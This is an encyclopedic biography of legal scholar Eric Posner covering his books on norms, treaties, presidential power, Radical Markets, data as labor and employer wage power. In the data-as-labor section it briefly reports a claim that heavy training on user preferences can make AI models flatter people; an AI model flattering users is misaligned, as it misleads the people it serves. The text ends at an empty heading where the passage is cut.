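# Eric A. Posner: legal scholar, Chicago law professor and antitrust official

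## Education, career, honours and books on law and government

Eric Andrew Posner (born 5 December 1965) is an American legal scholar who has taught at the University of Chicago Law School since 1998. His field is law and economics, which studies how people respond to the incentives that legal rules create. He has applied it to contracts, bankruptcy, treaties, the presidency, bank rescues and, since the late 2010s, employers' power over wages. In 2022 and 2023 he advised the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. More recently he has run experiments that compare AI models with federal judges.

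His father, Richard Posner, was one of the founders of law and economics. He joined the Chicago faculty in 1969, published the field's standard casebook in 1973 and served for 36 years as a federal appeals judge. He died on 10 November 2026 at 87 (University of Chicago Law School, 2026). His views on the efficiency of the common law, the law that judges make case by case, provoked debate. Much of Eric Posner's early work applied the same economic tools to areas where judges matter less, and examined what constrains neighbours, states and presidents when courts are unlikely to.

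### Career and honours

Posner earned a BA and an MA in philosophy from Yale in 1988 and a law degree from Harvard in 1991. He then clerked for a year for Judge Stephen F. Williams of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 1992 he joined the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president and executive agencies on what the law allows them to do. Agencies ordinarily treat its opinions as binding, so its lawyers see the executive branch deciding the limits of its own power, a subject Posner later wrote about at book length.

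He left in 1993 to become an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania. After a visiting term at Chicago in 1997, he moved there permanently in 1998, according to *Eric Posner*, his University of Chicago Law School faculty profile. *Eric A. Posner*, an early biography from the law school, lists his main interests as contract law, bankruptcy and the relation between law and social norms. From 1998 to 2011 he edited the *Journal of Legal Studies*, a Chicago journal that publishes economic and statistical research on law.

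The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Eric Posner* records his election to the academy in 2010 and credits him with fundamental contributions to contract, international and immigration law. He is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes influential summaries of American law. The institute's *Eric A. Posner* lists him as an adviser on its restatement of the law of restitution, which governs when people must give back gains they had no right to. In 2026 the University of Chicago chose him to give the Ryerson Lecture, scheduled for 16 April. The university has awarded this honour since 1972 for research of lasting significance. Its *Eric Posner to present 2026 Ryerson Lecture on AI* gives his subject as AI and the law.

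Other scholars cite Posner often. Leiter Reports' *Ten most cited law faculty in the U.S., 2019-2023* (2024) ranked him third among active American law professors, with about 2,090 citations, behind Cass Sunstein of Harvard and Erwin Chemerinsky of Berkeley. Leiter Reports (2024) also ranked him first in law and economics, with more than twice as many citations as the runner-up, Steven Shavell. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that he was the 25th most downloaded legal author of 2025 on SSRN, a large online archive of research papers. These counts don't distinguish agreement from rebuttal, and many scholars disputed his books on government.

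### Norms as signals

In *Law and Social Norms* (2000), Posner tried to explain why people follow many rules that no court enforces, such as bringing gifts to weddings, dressing soberly for job interviews, standing for the anthem, and avoiding people who don't do these things. His explanation did not assume that anyone values these customs for their own sake.

His argument starts from a familiar problem in game theory. Most worthwhile dealings, from business partnerships to marriages, last over time, and either side could gain at any moment by cheating. The prospect of future gains from the relationship discourages cheating, so patient people make better partners than impatient ones. But nobody can see another person's patience, so a patient person has reason to make a sacrifice that an impatient person would not find worthwhile.

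To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a partnership pays each partner 10 a year for as long as both keep faith, while cheating pays 25 once and ends it. A patient person, who values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, values the honest partnership at 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 and so keeps faith. An impatient person, who values each year at half the year before, values it at 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 and so takes the 25. If custom requires an opening gift costing 40, the patient person still comes out 60 ahead, but the impatient person stays away because cheating would bring in at most 25. Any gift costing between 25 and 100 separates the two.

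In Posner's theory, a gift need not be useful to signal that the giver is reliable. He concluded that a norm is often just whatever sacrifice people have come to read as a sign of reliability, and that it can be wasteful or cruel, as when a group makes members prove their loyalty by shunning outsiders. He had already argued in a 1996 article, *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms*, that lawmakers should not assume customs are efficient. His theory also gave them a reason to be cautious about compelling such behaviour. A law that requires respect for the flag makes that respect less informative, because people who would never have shown it freely now show it too.

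Richard McAdams, a legal scholar with a rival theory, reviewed the book in *Signaling Discount Rates* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2001). He objected that partners care about many traits besides patience, and that people also conform because they want others to think well of them, which requires no calculation about future deals. The objection has force because, if almost any sacrifice can serve as a signal, the theory predicts that a group will have norms but not which ones. Posner returned to the model in a 2002 article, listed in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) as *The Signaling Model of Social Norms: Further Thoughts*. The model is most persuasive for customs that are plainly meant to be expensive, such as lavish gifts, and much weaker for ordinary courtesy, which takes a cheat almost no effort.

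### States and treaties

States, too, deal with each other over long periods without a court that can reliably compel them. Posner wrote *The Limits of International Law* (2005) with Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who had headed the Office of Legal Counsel. They assumed that states pursue their interests as their leaders see them, and that complying with international law is not itself one of those interests. Their claim was that what lawyers call compliance then comes down to four patterns:

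- **Coincidence of interest.** Each state does what it would have done anyway. Two navies leave each other's fishing boats alone because seizing them isn't worth the trouble.
- **Coercion.** A strong state makes a weaker one behave as the strong one prefers.
- **Coordination.** Both states gain from following the same rule and neither gains by departing from it, as with a shared signal for ships at sea.
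- **Cooperation.** Each could gain by cheating once but holds back because the other would retaliate, which is the partnership problem again with governments in place of traders.

In 1900 the United States Supreme Court held that international custom protected coastal fishing vessels from capture in wartime. Goldsmith and Posner reviewed the history behind the ruling and argued that navies had spared the boats when they had little military reason to take them, and had seized them when they did. On this reading, the custom described how navies behaved but had little influence on it. In their theory, treaties influence behaviour somewhat more because they specify which acts count as cheating, but cooperation among many states remains hard because each would rather let the others punish a violator.

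Andrew Guzman gave the strongest reply in *How International Law Works* (2008), because he accepted the premise that states are self-interested and still reached a more hopeful conclusion. Guzman argued that when a state breaks its word, its later promises are worth less, so a legal commitment changes what is in the state's interest. Goldsmith and Posner gave reputation less weight. The dispute is therefore partly about facts, such as how much breaking a trade promise damages a government's credibility in arms control. Goldsmith and Posner's assumption that states place no value on compliance for its own sake is harder to test, and it excludes from the start the explanation that many international lawyers favour.

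In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), Posner and his co-author judged that the book had aged well. They wrote that sceptical, social-scientific work had become normal in the field, and that the idealism they had attacked could not explain why governments were turning away from international institutions. Posner has kept the same tone in the press. In 2026, after President Trump threatened on social media to destroy a civilisation shortly before a ceasefire with Iran, Posner told Politico that the United States had long demanded compliance from others while exempting itself from key rules.

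*The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014) extended Posner's scepticism about international law to human rights treaties, which place the heaviest demands on governments. He began by observing that the great majority of countries have ratified most of the main human rights treaties, yet many of them still torture prisoners, jail critics and deny women equality. He attributed this partly to weak enforcement, arguing that foreign governments seldom make real sacrifices to punish abuses that do not affect their own citizens.

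He put more weight on a problem inside the treaties. They contain so many rights, in such general terms, that a government can nearly always defend a failure on one by pointing to its spending on another. In many countries, for example, local police torture suspects without orders from above, and a government that wanted to stop them would have to pay for inspectors, better officers and better courts. A poor country could answer that the same money would help more people if it went to clinics. The treaties provide no way to weigh one against the other. Posner preferred that rich countries drop the legal language and treat the matter as development, with aid that donors test for results. He had sketched this position in the 2008 article *Human Welfare, Not Human Rights*.

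The best opposing evidence was already in print. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that ratification improved conduct in some places, chiefly countries between dictatorship and settled democracy, where citizens had both a reason to invoke a treaty and enough freedom to do it. Posner had published sceptical comments on her book in 2012. Christopher Fariss raised a different challenge in 2014, arguing that the yearly reports behind most human rights statistics had grown stricter, so flat scores could hide real progress.

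If Fariss is right, Posner's account of stagnation is too pessimistic, though better conduct does not by itself prove that treaties caused it. Posner and Adam Chilton, now the Law School's dean, pursued that point in *Treaties and Human Rights: The Role of Long-Term Trends* (2018), urging researchers to account for changes already under way before governments signed. Simmons's finding holds up better against this concern than a general claim that treaties work would, because Simmons identifies the countries where an effect should appear and the people who would bring it about.

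### The president and the law

*The Executive Unbound* (2011), which Posner wrote with the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, argues that "liberal legalism" no longer describes American government. The term is their name for the modern version of James Madison's belief that dividing government restrains the president, because Congress makes policy, the president carries it out, and each branch has a motive to resist the others.

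They argued that Congress and the courts are slow and know less than the executive about fast-moving events. Congress therefore delegates power to the executive, in ordinary times because a modern economy needs more rules than legislators can write, and in emergencies because somebody has to act at once. After the attacks of September 2001, and again in the financial collapse of 2008, it passed broad grants of authority within weeks. Courts mostly defer to the executive. Soon after the book appeared, Posner added another example on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy. Congress had refused to authorise Bill Clinton's intervention in Kosovo in 1999, but he intervened anyway. When Barack Obama intervened in Libya in 2011, Posner called Congress "supine even by Congress' usual standards."

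Posner and Vermeule attribute to politics most of the restraint on presidents that lawyers credit to the separation of powers. Presidents need votes, allies in their party and a public willing to believe them, and a president whom people distrust has less room to act. A well-meaning president must therefore prove good motives to people who cannot see them, as the patient trader must in *Law and Social Norms*. Posner and Vermeule had suggested costly signals for doing so in a 2007 article, *The Credible Executive*, such as appointing members of the other party or submitting to independent commissions.

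Critics attacked both the description and the comfort that the authors drew from it. Healy (2011), writing from the libertarian right in *Hail to the Tyrant*, pointed out the book's debt to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. He did not treat that debt as a refutation, and granted that Schmitt's view of legislatures as too slow for modern events was partly accurate. Goldsmith, Posner's former co-author, disagreed about the facts. His *Power and Constraint* (2012) described courts, Congress, inspectors general, government lawyers and the press pushing back against George W. Bush and Obama on counterterrorism. Mortenson reviewed the two books together and reached the verdict stated in his title, *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*.

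In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) asked what would be lost if Posner and Vermeule were right. He defended the separation of government tasks for its own sake rather than as a safeguard against concentrated power. Under separated powers, a legislature must lay down a rule that applies to everyone, and a court must find that a particular person's conduct falls under it, before officials can act against that person. Waldron argued that this process treats people with more respect than a single decision to deal with them. He also held that lawmaking, judging and administering each have an integrity that merging them would destroy.

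Popularity cannot provide what Waldron describes. A president may have every political reason to act moderately and still decide someone's fate in one step, without a general rule or a hearing. Posner and Vermeule can reply that their book describes how government works, but that doesn't defend their advice that readers accept it.

In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, a blog post from early in Donald Trump's first term, Posner rejected as a caricature the charge that he had imagined a president without limits. He pointed out that Congress had handed over most of the power voluntarily and could formally take it back. He expected a failed Trump presidency to end much as Nixon's had, with new statutes to rein in the office, and he expected those statutes to erode as the ones of the 1970s had. He also wrote that he had changed his mind and now thought courts should check whether agencies weigh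 the costs and benefits of their rules. He kept his main position, writing, "If the choice is between action and gridlock, I still prefer action."

Posner and the political scientist Lee Epstein reported in 2018 that the Supreme Court had become less deferential to presidents since the 1980s. Their 2016 paper found that justices side with the government more often while the president who appointed them is in office. In *Tyrannophobia*, a 2012 essay, Posner and Vermeule had argued that Americans fear dictatorship more than the evidence warrants, but in *The Demagogue's Playbook* (2020) Posner treated Trump as a real danger to American institutions. The book traces the demagogue from the founders' fears through Andrew Jackson to Trump.

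Trump's second term strains the 2011 thesis more than anything before it. The University of Chicago Law School lists eight journal articles by Posner for 2025 and 2026. Most concern employers or antitrust, and none has presidential power in its title. Other writers have supplied the evidence. In *Unsettling the Presidency*, Shaw (2026) describes a president who extracts settlements from media companies, universities and law firms on terms that reflect his own view of the law, and concludes that law now hardly constrains such disputes. In *Trump's Constitutional Dictatorship*, Danner (2026) considers Trump the only president to have imposed a "constitutional dictatorship" without a true emergency.

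So far this supports Posner and Vermeule's view that law does little to restrain presidents, but it casts doubt on their confidence that politics will. The press, the universities and the bar help the public judge a president, and a president who can force them to accept his terms weakens the political check the book relies on. Danner's point also counts against the book, which expects a president's freedom to act to grow in emergencies, because here it grew without one.

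Courts still play a part too. Segall (2026), in *The Biggest Damn Fool Mistake*, notes that the Supreme Court let deportations to third countries resume and let work on the president's ballroom continue, but refused to let the Postal Service rewrite mail-ballot rules fifty days before the midterm elections. Trump has said he regrets appointing three of the justices because they voted against him too often. The ballot ruling matters most for the thesis because elections are the main political restraint on a president's party, and here a court order protected the rules under which one took place.

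### Other books and the turn to market power

In *Last Resort* (2018), Posner extended his interest in emergencies to the financial rescues of 2008. He defended them as necessary but argued that officials had sometimes exceeded their legal powers, notably in the terms they imposed on the insurer AIG, and that Congress should openly give the Federal Reserve the authority it needs as lender of last resort. The *Financial Times* named the book among its books of the year. His other books include *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006, with Matthew Adler), *Terror in the Balance* (2007, with Vermeule), *The Perils of Global Legalism* (2009), *Climate Change Justice* (2010, with David Weisbach) and *Economic Foundations of International Law* (2013, with Alan Sykes).

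In most of these works, Posner doubts that law achieves what its admirers claim. From about 2017 he wrote increasingly about how new law could address market power, the ability of a seller or buyer to move a price away from its competitive level. Market power is called monopoly when a seller can charge more than the competitive price, as the only seller of a good can, and monopsony when a buyer, such as an employer, can pay less. He took up monopoly first, in the 2017 article *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, written with the economist Glen Weyl, and the two used it as a starting point for *Radical Markets* in 2018.

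## Radical Markets, written with Glen Weyl

Weyl finished his undergraduate degree at Princeton in 2007 and his doctorate in 2008, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly article "Radical Markets" (2018). He taught at Chicago before joining Microsoft as a researcher. He and Posner first wrote together about finance, proposing in 2013 that a federal agency approve new financial products before banks could sell them, much as regulators approve drugs. They then published articles on voting in 2014 and 2015, and the article on property in 2017. *Radical Markets* drew on all this work and added chapters on migration and data.

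Posner and Weyl wanted to explain why rich countries had both slow growth and rising inequality, which they called "stagnequality". They blamed market power. A company with market power sells less and hires fewer people than a competitive one would, so the economy produces less, and the extra profit goes to owners, who are mostly rich already. They also argued that some useful markets don't exist. In *Why Markets?*, Dagan (2019) summarises their remedy as keeping markets as the main way of organising society but redesigning them, even at the cost of private property and "one person, one vote".

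### A property tax that owners set themselves

The most drastic proposal starts from the claim that ordinary ownership is a form of monopoly. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 to its owner and $450,000 to a buyer. Both would gain from a sale at any price in between, but the owner doesn't know the buyer's limit and may lose the sale by holding out for $480,000. In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl (2017) argued that the owner has a small monopoly, since nobody else can sell that house, and that the same problem affects used cars, patents, radio spectrum and whole companies.

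Their solution adapts an idea the economist Arnold Harberger proposed in the 1960s. Owners would list their possessions in a public register, each at a price they chose and could change later. They would pay a yearly tax on that price and have to sell to anyone who offered it. *Radical Markets* suggests a rate of about 7% for a typical asset, because such assets change hands roughly every fourteen years.

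An owner who declares her house at $400,000 therefore owes $28,000 a year. If a stranger pays $400,000, she must hand over the house, even if she would rather stay. The rate discourages her from declaring a value that is too high or too low. Suppose the house is worth $400,000 to her, and the chance that somebody will pay that in a given year is 7%. Declaring $500,000 costs her another $7,000 in tax. A sale would then bring her $100,000 more than the house is worth to her, but the higher price puts some buyers off, so the chance of a sale is below 7% and she loses on average. Declaring $300,000 saves her $7,000 in tax but gives her a more than 7% chance of losing $100,000.

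The tax also discourages owners from improving their houses, since a renovation that adds $20,000 to a house's value adds $1,400 to the yearly bill. Posner and Weyl answered that even a moderate tax brings much of the benefit, because waste from overpricing grows with the square of the markup. Cutting the markup by a third therefore removes five-ninths of the waste. They also suggested deductions for upkeep. In an example from their article, maintenance that adds $10,000 to a $150,000 house lowers a 10% tax from $15,000 to $14,000.

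Posner and Weyl would return the tax revenue to the public, partly as an equal cash payment. In the book, they estimate this payment at about $5,300 a year per person, or more than $20,000 for a family of four. They also expect asset prices to fall by a third to two-thirds, which would help buyers but could leave people owing more on their mortgages than their homes were worth. They replied that governments could phase the tax in and compensate those who lost. Their estimates of the gain in national output range from about 1% to 5%, which is useful but modest for such a large upheaval.

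Many readers objected that people are attached to their homes. A reviewer at Econlib called the property proposal "absolutely horrific". Posner told the University of Chicago Law School, in *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market*, that it was "probably the most radical and alarming" of the five proposals. He and Weyl answered that people who wanted to stay could declare a high price and compensate everyone else through the tax. They allowed exceptions such as family heirlooms, and proposed starting with things few people love, such as grazing rights and broadcast spectrum. They also thought weaker attachment to possessions would be healthy, because people might put more feeling into their relationships.

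Owners who want to stay can declare a high price, but this is expensive. An owner who doubles the figure to $800,000 for safety pays $56,000 a year in tax, which a rich neighbour equally attached to their home can afford more easily. In *Property Attachments*, Lee Anne Fennell identified another problem, which no declared price solves. She imagined a row of friends whose homes are worth $400,000 each to them while they all live there. If a developer buys out everyone but one, the last home may be worth only $100,000 to its owner, who has paid tax on the higher figure for years and gets no compensation for the loss. She also pointed out that an owner under this tax could not count on staying even another month, which is less security than a tenant has under a lease.

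Her objections matter much less for radio spectrum or a mining lease, where the case for the tax is strongest. Taiwan's experience supports one part of the design, the rule that anyone can buy at the declared price. Landowners there declared the value of their own land but understated it, because only the government could buy and it seldom did. Understatement would be much riskier if any buyer could take the land at that price.

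### Quadratic voting

Ordinary ballots count a mild preference and a strong one equally. Under quadratic voting, everyone receives the same number of "voice credits" and can save them for the questions they care about most. Casting *n* votes on one question uses *n*² credits. A voter with 16 credits can cast four votes on one question (4² = 16) or eight votes in all, two on each of four questions (4 × 2² = 16).

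Because the cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, each extra vote on a question costs more than the last. The first costs one credit, the second three, the third five and the fourth seven. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her, so somebody who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. If every vote cost the same, she would do best to spend all her credits on the question she cared about most, and the totals would show little about how much she cared. In a vote on a plan, three people who mildly oppose it might cast one vote each, while a fourth who supports it and has four times as much at stake casts four. The plan would then pass 4 to 3, though it would lose an ordinary vote 3 to 1.

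This works only if people vote independently. One person who spends 16 credits on a question gets four votes, but if she can spread them among 16 friends who each cast one vote for her side, they get 16 votes. A group that coordinates can therefore outvote a larger number of people acting alone. Rules against trading credits could stop vote-buying, but they can't stop spouses or members of a church from wanting the same thing. Posner accepted that people might game any of the proposals, so he wanted small trials first.

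Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in April 2019. They had about $40 million to spend and 107 bills that would have cost about $120 million. Each of the 41 members received 100 credits, enough for ten votes on a single bill. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. No member could have supplied more than a sixth of that total, so the result showed broad support as well as strong feeling. The vote gave party leaders a ranking they could use, but there was no ordinary ballot for comparison, so nobody can say how much quadratic voting changed the result. In a 2020 interview with Five Books, Weyl said that Colorado's executive branch had since used the method to settle budget disputes, and that Taiwan had used it to score public technology competitions.

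### Migrant sponsors and institutional investors

Posner and Weyl also proposed letting ordinary citizens, not just employers, sponsor migrant workers in return for a share of the gains. They compared the scheme to the American au pair program and said the workers would need legal protection. They hoped the scheme would give people who see migrants as competitors a reason to welcome them. But a worker whose visa depends on one household may find it hard to complain.

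The investor proposal concerns firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which own large stakes in most big American companies. A fund that owns part of every airline gains little when one airline takes passengers from another by cutting fares. Posner and Weyl would let large funds diversify across industries but not within them. José Azar and colleagues had estimated that common ownership raised airline fares by 3% to 7%, though later researchers using similar data disputed the result.

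### Data as labor

The book's last proposal is to pay people for producing the data that companies use to train AI systems. Posner and Weyl argued for this in the book and in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Posner announced on his blog in *Data as labor, and the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018). Much of the economic argument, however, comes from *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, a short paper that Weyl wrote with Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and others, but without Posner. It sets out the reasoning in detail.

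Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer at Microsoft, also co-wrote the paper. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) he had attacked the bargain in which people give up their data in return for free online services. Machine translation was one of his examples. It relies on huge numbers of sentences that human translators have already translated, and those translators get nothing when the software uses their work. Lanier wanted everyone whose data a system used to receive small payments. Weyl and his co-authors accepted that criticism and added ideas from labour economics about why people aren't paid for their data and how they might win payment.

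Posner and Weyl began with how AI systems learn. Early researchers tried to write rules for tasks such as translation, and mostly failed. Machine learning instead fits a system to many examples of people doing the task. In their view, the people who supply these examples contribute to production, as programmers and computers do, even if they were only chatting or shopping at the time.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues blamed history and monopsony for the lack of payment for users' data. Early internet companies gave services away to attract users, then paid for them with targeted advertising. By the time the data became valuable for training AI, people were used to handing it over and few knew about its new use. The few very large platforms had a strong incentive not to change this.

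As evidence, the paper cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. When pay fell, the amount of work people offered fell by a much smaller proportion. In standard theory, if a 10% pay cut loses only 5% of the work, the buyer's most profitable wage is one-third of what the work is worth to the buyer. Weyl's team found people even less responsive in a Microsoft programme that gave users points for searching with Bing. These results make buyer power plausible, but they come from people who were already receiving pay or points. They don't show what a competitive market would pay for the data people leave behind while using free services they value, such as email or maps.

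The authors expected payment to improve the data itself. Companies that depend on free data collect a great deal about shopping and entertainment but much less about skilled work, because skilled people expect wages and their employers guard their records. Paying people who know a subject would produce better examples than asking website visitors to label pictures before they can enter. The authors also expected payment to spread income. They note that leading technology companies are worth as much as Walmart or more but employ between a tenth and a hundredth as many people.

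How much a household could earn depends on assumptions about the future. The paper says only that data work could become "a significant fraction of national income", and cites a forecast that AI might automate half of all jobs. If AI had made up a tenth of the American economy in 2018, it would have been worth about $2 trillion. If data providers had received two-thirds of that, close to labour's usual share of income, a family of four would have earned about $17,000. If AI had made up a hundredth of the economy, the family would have earned about $1,700. Both estimates are generous, because programmers and other employees would also have to be paid out of the two-thirds.

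No single user could bargain for such sums, so Posner and Weyl proposed data labor unions. A union would control access to its members' data, negotiate a price and, if talks failed, cut off the supply. It could also certify the data's quality and help members learn more valuable kinds of work. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought that rival technology companies might help by offering to pay for data, and that governments could strengthen people's rights to withdraw their data and take it elsewhere. They hoped to set the payments using statistical methods that estimate how much each example changes a system's predictions.

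### Testing the case for paying people

For most people that estimate would be close to zero. When a company uses a million similar examples to estimate something, adding one more typically reduces the error by about one part in two million. Sharing out profits would also yield small sums. Facebook earned about $16 billion in 2017 and had about 2.1 billion monthly users, so its entire profit came to less than $8 per user.

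Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accepted that extra data soon stops helping with any fixed task, but argued that larger collections make harder tasks possible, so the value of extra data across all tasks may fall slowly or even rise. The rate affects how much of a system's value would go to contributors. If ten times as much data doubles that value, paying everyone the value of their last contribution would use up about 30% of the total. If it adds only a tenth, the payments would use up about 4%. If value rose faster than the amount of data, the payments would exceed the system's value, and the money would have to be divided some other way.

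The small value of one person's data is therefore a good argument against paying users individually, but a weaker one against a union that can withhold millions of people's data at once. Such a union's gains would depend on its bargaining strength as well as on what the data added, unlike in the competitive market that the rest of the book recommends. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) gives a reason to accept this difference. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero, and the people who produce it earn nothing unless they can limit who gets it.

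A newer objection is that AI companies may no longer need much data from their users. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, date the change to late 2024. Until then, companies improved their best models mainly by training them on more human writing. Since then, they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Companies now compete to build good problems and virtual environments for this training. Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant", and that too much training on users' preferences can make a model flatter people instead of helping them.

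If they are right, a union of ordinary chatbot users would have little to withhold in a strike. But reinforcement learning starts from a model trained on an enormous amount of human text, so the claim that AI depends on people's work still holds for what they have already written. That favours authors and publishers over users in general. Experts who design problems or check answers also have something to sell, but companies generally have to pay them already.

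Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that human data could become important again as AI takes on physical work. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, and they ask who would then pay whom. Their evidence of fierce competition among AI companies also somewhat weakens the monopsony claim, since companies competing for customers may compete for good data too. But they did not study the market for training data, and a company with many competitors for its customers can still face little competition as a buyer.

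Julian Jonker, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned the comparison with labour because people ordinarily think of work as taking effort and mattering to others, and scrolling through a website seldom qualifies. He still thought labour law a useful model, because users have much the same weak bargaining position with platforms as workers have with employers. On that view, the case for data unions doesn't depend on users doing work in the ordinary sense.

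### Reception and Weyl's change of mind

*The Economist* named *Radical Markets* one of its best books of 2018, and by Weyl's count the book drew roughly a hundred reviews. Many reviewers admired its ambition more than its proposals. The economist David Levine, among the least impressed, called the investor plan "reasonably well thought out" but found most other mechanisms unsuited to the problems they address, according to his abstract, reproduced in *David Levine on market design* (2020). Nintil's *Critiques of Radical Markets* rated the property tax and quadratic voting as the strongest parts and data as labor as the weakest.

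Dagan made a more basic criticism. He shared Posner and Weyl's dislike of market power but thought they judged markets almost entirely by how much welfare they produce. He valued markets because they let people direct their own lives, and a home that anyone can buy at any moment gives its owner little security to plan. On those grounds, a tax could be wrong even if it made everyone richer.

Weyl came to agree with some of the critics. He founded RadicalxChange, a movement to test and develop the book's ideas. In December 2020 he criticized those ideas in an essay, *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (Weyl, 2020), calling the book "profoundly economistic". He and Posner had designed rules for separate individuals who care only about their own money and the result, although the book's main subject was value that people create together. Couples and colleagues do not fit that description, because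 each person gains when the others do.

He applied this to all five proposals. He wrote that any workable version of the property tax would need to give communities a say in who could buy and where the money went, which Fennell's row of friends also suggests. He argued that people accused of collusion in quadratic voting were often just acting on the social ties that the method was supposed to serve. He also wrote that businesses matching sponsors with migrants might keep most of the gains, and that the investor chapter left out what unions could do about market power.

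Weyl thought the book's discussion of data had paid too much attention to users' share of the money and too little to privacy and false information. He added that most data is about several people. A photograph or message reveals something about everyone in it, so one person can't properly own it or sell it alone. This strengthens the argument for collective bargaining but undermines the idea of a personal wage for personal data. He still supported experiments with all these ideas and said he knew of no serious harm from the experiments already under way.

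The essay represents only Weyl's views. In 2018, Posner had described himself and Weyl as "radicals, not revolutionaries", who would start with narrow trials and expand only what worked. His later work continued the book's focus on market power, beginning with a 2018 article on employers that he wrote with Weyl and the economist Suresh Naidu.

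## Employers' power over wages and the Justice Department post

American antitrust law forbids firms to restrict competition whether they are buying or selling. For decades, though, regulators asked whether a merger would raise prices but almost never whether it would lower pay. Naidu, Posner and Weyl (2018), in *Antitrust Remedies for Labor Market Power*, found no economic or legal reason for this difference and proposed ways to measure the harm to workers. Posner expanded the argument in his book *How Antitrust Failed Workers* (2021). A few months later he joined the Justice Department, one of the agencies he had criticised.

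### How an employer's power lowers pay

In a fully competitive market, an employer that paid a worker less than her output was worth would lose her to a rival. Real workers don't leave so readily. Looking for a job takes time, the next one may have worse hours or a longer commute, and there may be few other employers nearby. Economists measure how strongly workers respond with a number called the elasticity of labor supply, written here as *e*. If an employer raises pay by 1%, its workforce grows by *e*%. Its most profitable wage is then

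wage = value of the worker's output × *e* / (1 + *e*)

If *e* is 4, a worker who produces $25 an hour earns 25 × 4/5 = $20. To see why $20 is the most profitable wage for the employer, suppose it has 100 workers. A 1% raise would cost 20 cents an hour for each worker, or $20 in total. It would also attract four more workers, who would each produce about $5 an hour more than they were paid, and that gain of about $20 would offset the cost. If the wage were $18, a raise would bring in more than it cost, while at $22 the employer would make more by cutting pay.

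The employer also hires fewer people than a competitive one would, because attracting one more worker means paying all the others more. Naidu and colleagues used this point to argue that these low wages don't lead to low prices, contrary to a common hope. A firm with fewer workers produces less, so prices rise or, if it has many competitors as a seller, stay the same. The argument assumes that an employer has to pay similar workers the same wage. The article notes that software for predicting what pay each worker would accept could weaken that assumption.

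How far employers can hold down wages depends on *e*, which economists long assumed was very high. At 100, a worker whose output is worth $50,000 a year earns about $49,500, but at 3 she earns $37,500. The estimates that Naidu and colleagues collected ran from 0.1, for hospital nurses, to 4.2. One of the cleanest came from Mexico, where researchers randomly varied the pay advertised for government jobs and found an elasticity of 2.15. For low-skilled workers in general, the article gives a range of 1 to 3. That is surprisingly low, given how many kinds of business hire cleaners and guards, but these workers often lack a car or childcare, or don't know about other openings.

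Using an elasticity of 3 for the whole economy, Naidu and colleagues estimated that employers' power reduces output and employment by about 13%. This figure deserves caution because it comes from a simplified model in which a 30% tax on labor makes the damage much larger. Geoffrey Manne and Brian Albrecht later pointed out on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market that the lowest elasticities imply that workers receive about 8% of national income, when the true share is around 60%. An elasticity of 0.1 therefore can't apply to the whole economy, though it might still apply to nurses in a town with few hospitals.

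### Testing a merger

Regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A single firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. Naidu and colleagues imagined a small town where four equal firms make widgets and employ all the local widget specialists. The index for the specialists' labor market is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of the firms merge, it rises to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750.

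The federal guidelines then in force presumed a merger illegal if it raised the index by more than 200 points and left it above 2,500. Regulators who looked only at products would miss this merger. If the four firms sell nationwide and each has 1% of sales, alongside 96 others of the same size, the merger would raise the product index only from 100 to 102. It would also have little effect on the firms' cleaners, because they can work for employers in any industry.

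The result depends on which jobs count as one market. Naidu and colleagues adapted a standard test, asking whether a single employer of all the specialists could profitably cut their pay by 5%, say from $80,000 to $76,000. If too many would leave for other work, the market includes more than the specialists' jobs. It can also include only some of them. For example, if only the two merging firms run night shifts, people who need to work at night may have no other employer to choose from.

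Their second method estimates how many of the workers who quit one merging firm over a pay cut would join the other, so it doesn't require drawing a boundary. In the example of the worker who is paid $20 an hour and produces $25, each person who quits before the merger costs the firm $5 an hour. If half of those who quit would go to the merger partner, the merged company keeps that $5 half the time, so a pay cut costs it $2.50 an hour less per person lost. Unless the merger raises workers' productivity by at least about that much, it will tend to push pay down. For mergers that fail either test, Naidu and colleagues proposed simulating the local labor market in detail, as regulators already do for products.

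They tried the methods on a hypothetical merger between two of three equal hospitals. The index would rise from 3,333 to 5,556, and published estimates implied that a nurse's $70,000 salary would fall by between $4,550 and $6,300. Those estimates rest on comparisons of wages across more and less concentrated markets, which can mislead. Prager (2025) explains in *Antitrust Enforcement in Labor Markets*, a review for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that if a market's smallest employer becomes more productive, it grows and pays more. Concentration then falls while wages rise, though neither change caused the other.

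### Why workers seldom sued, and what Posner proposed

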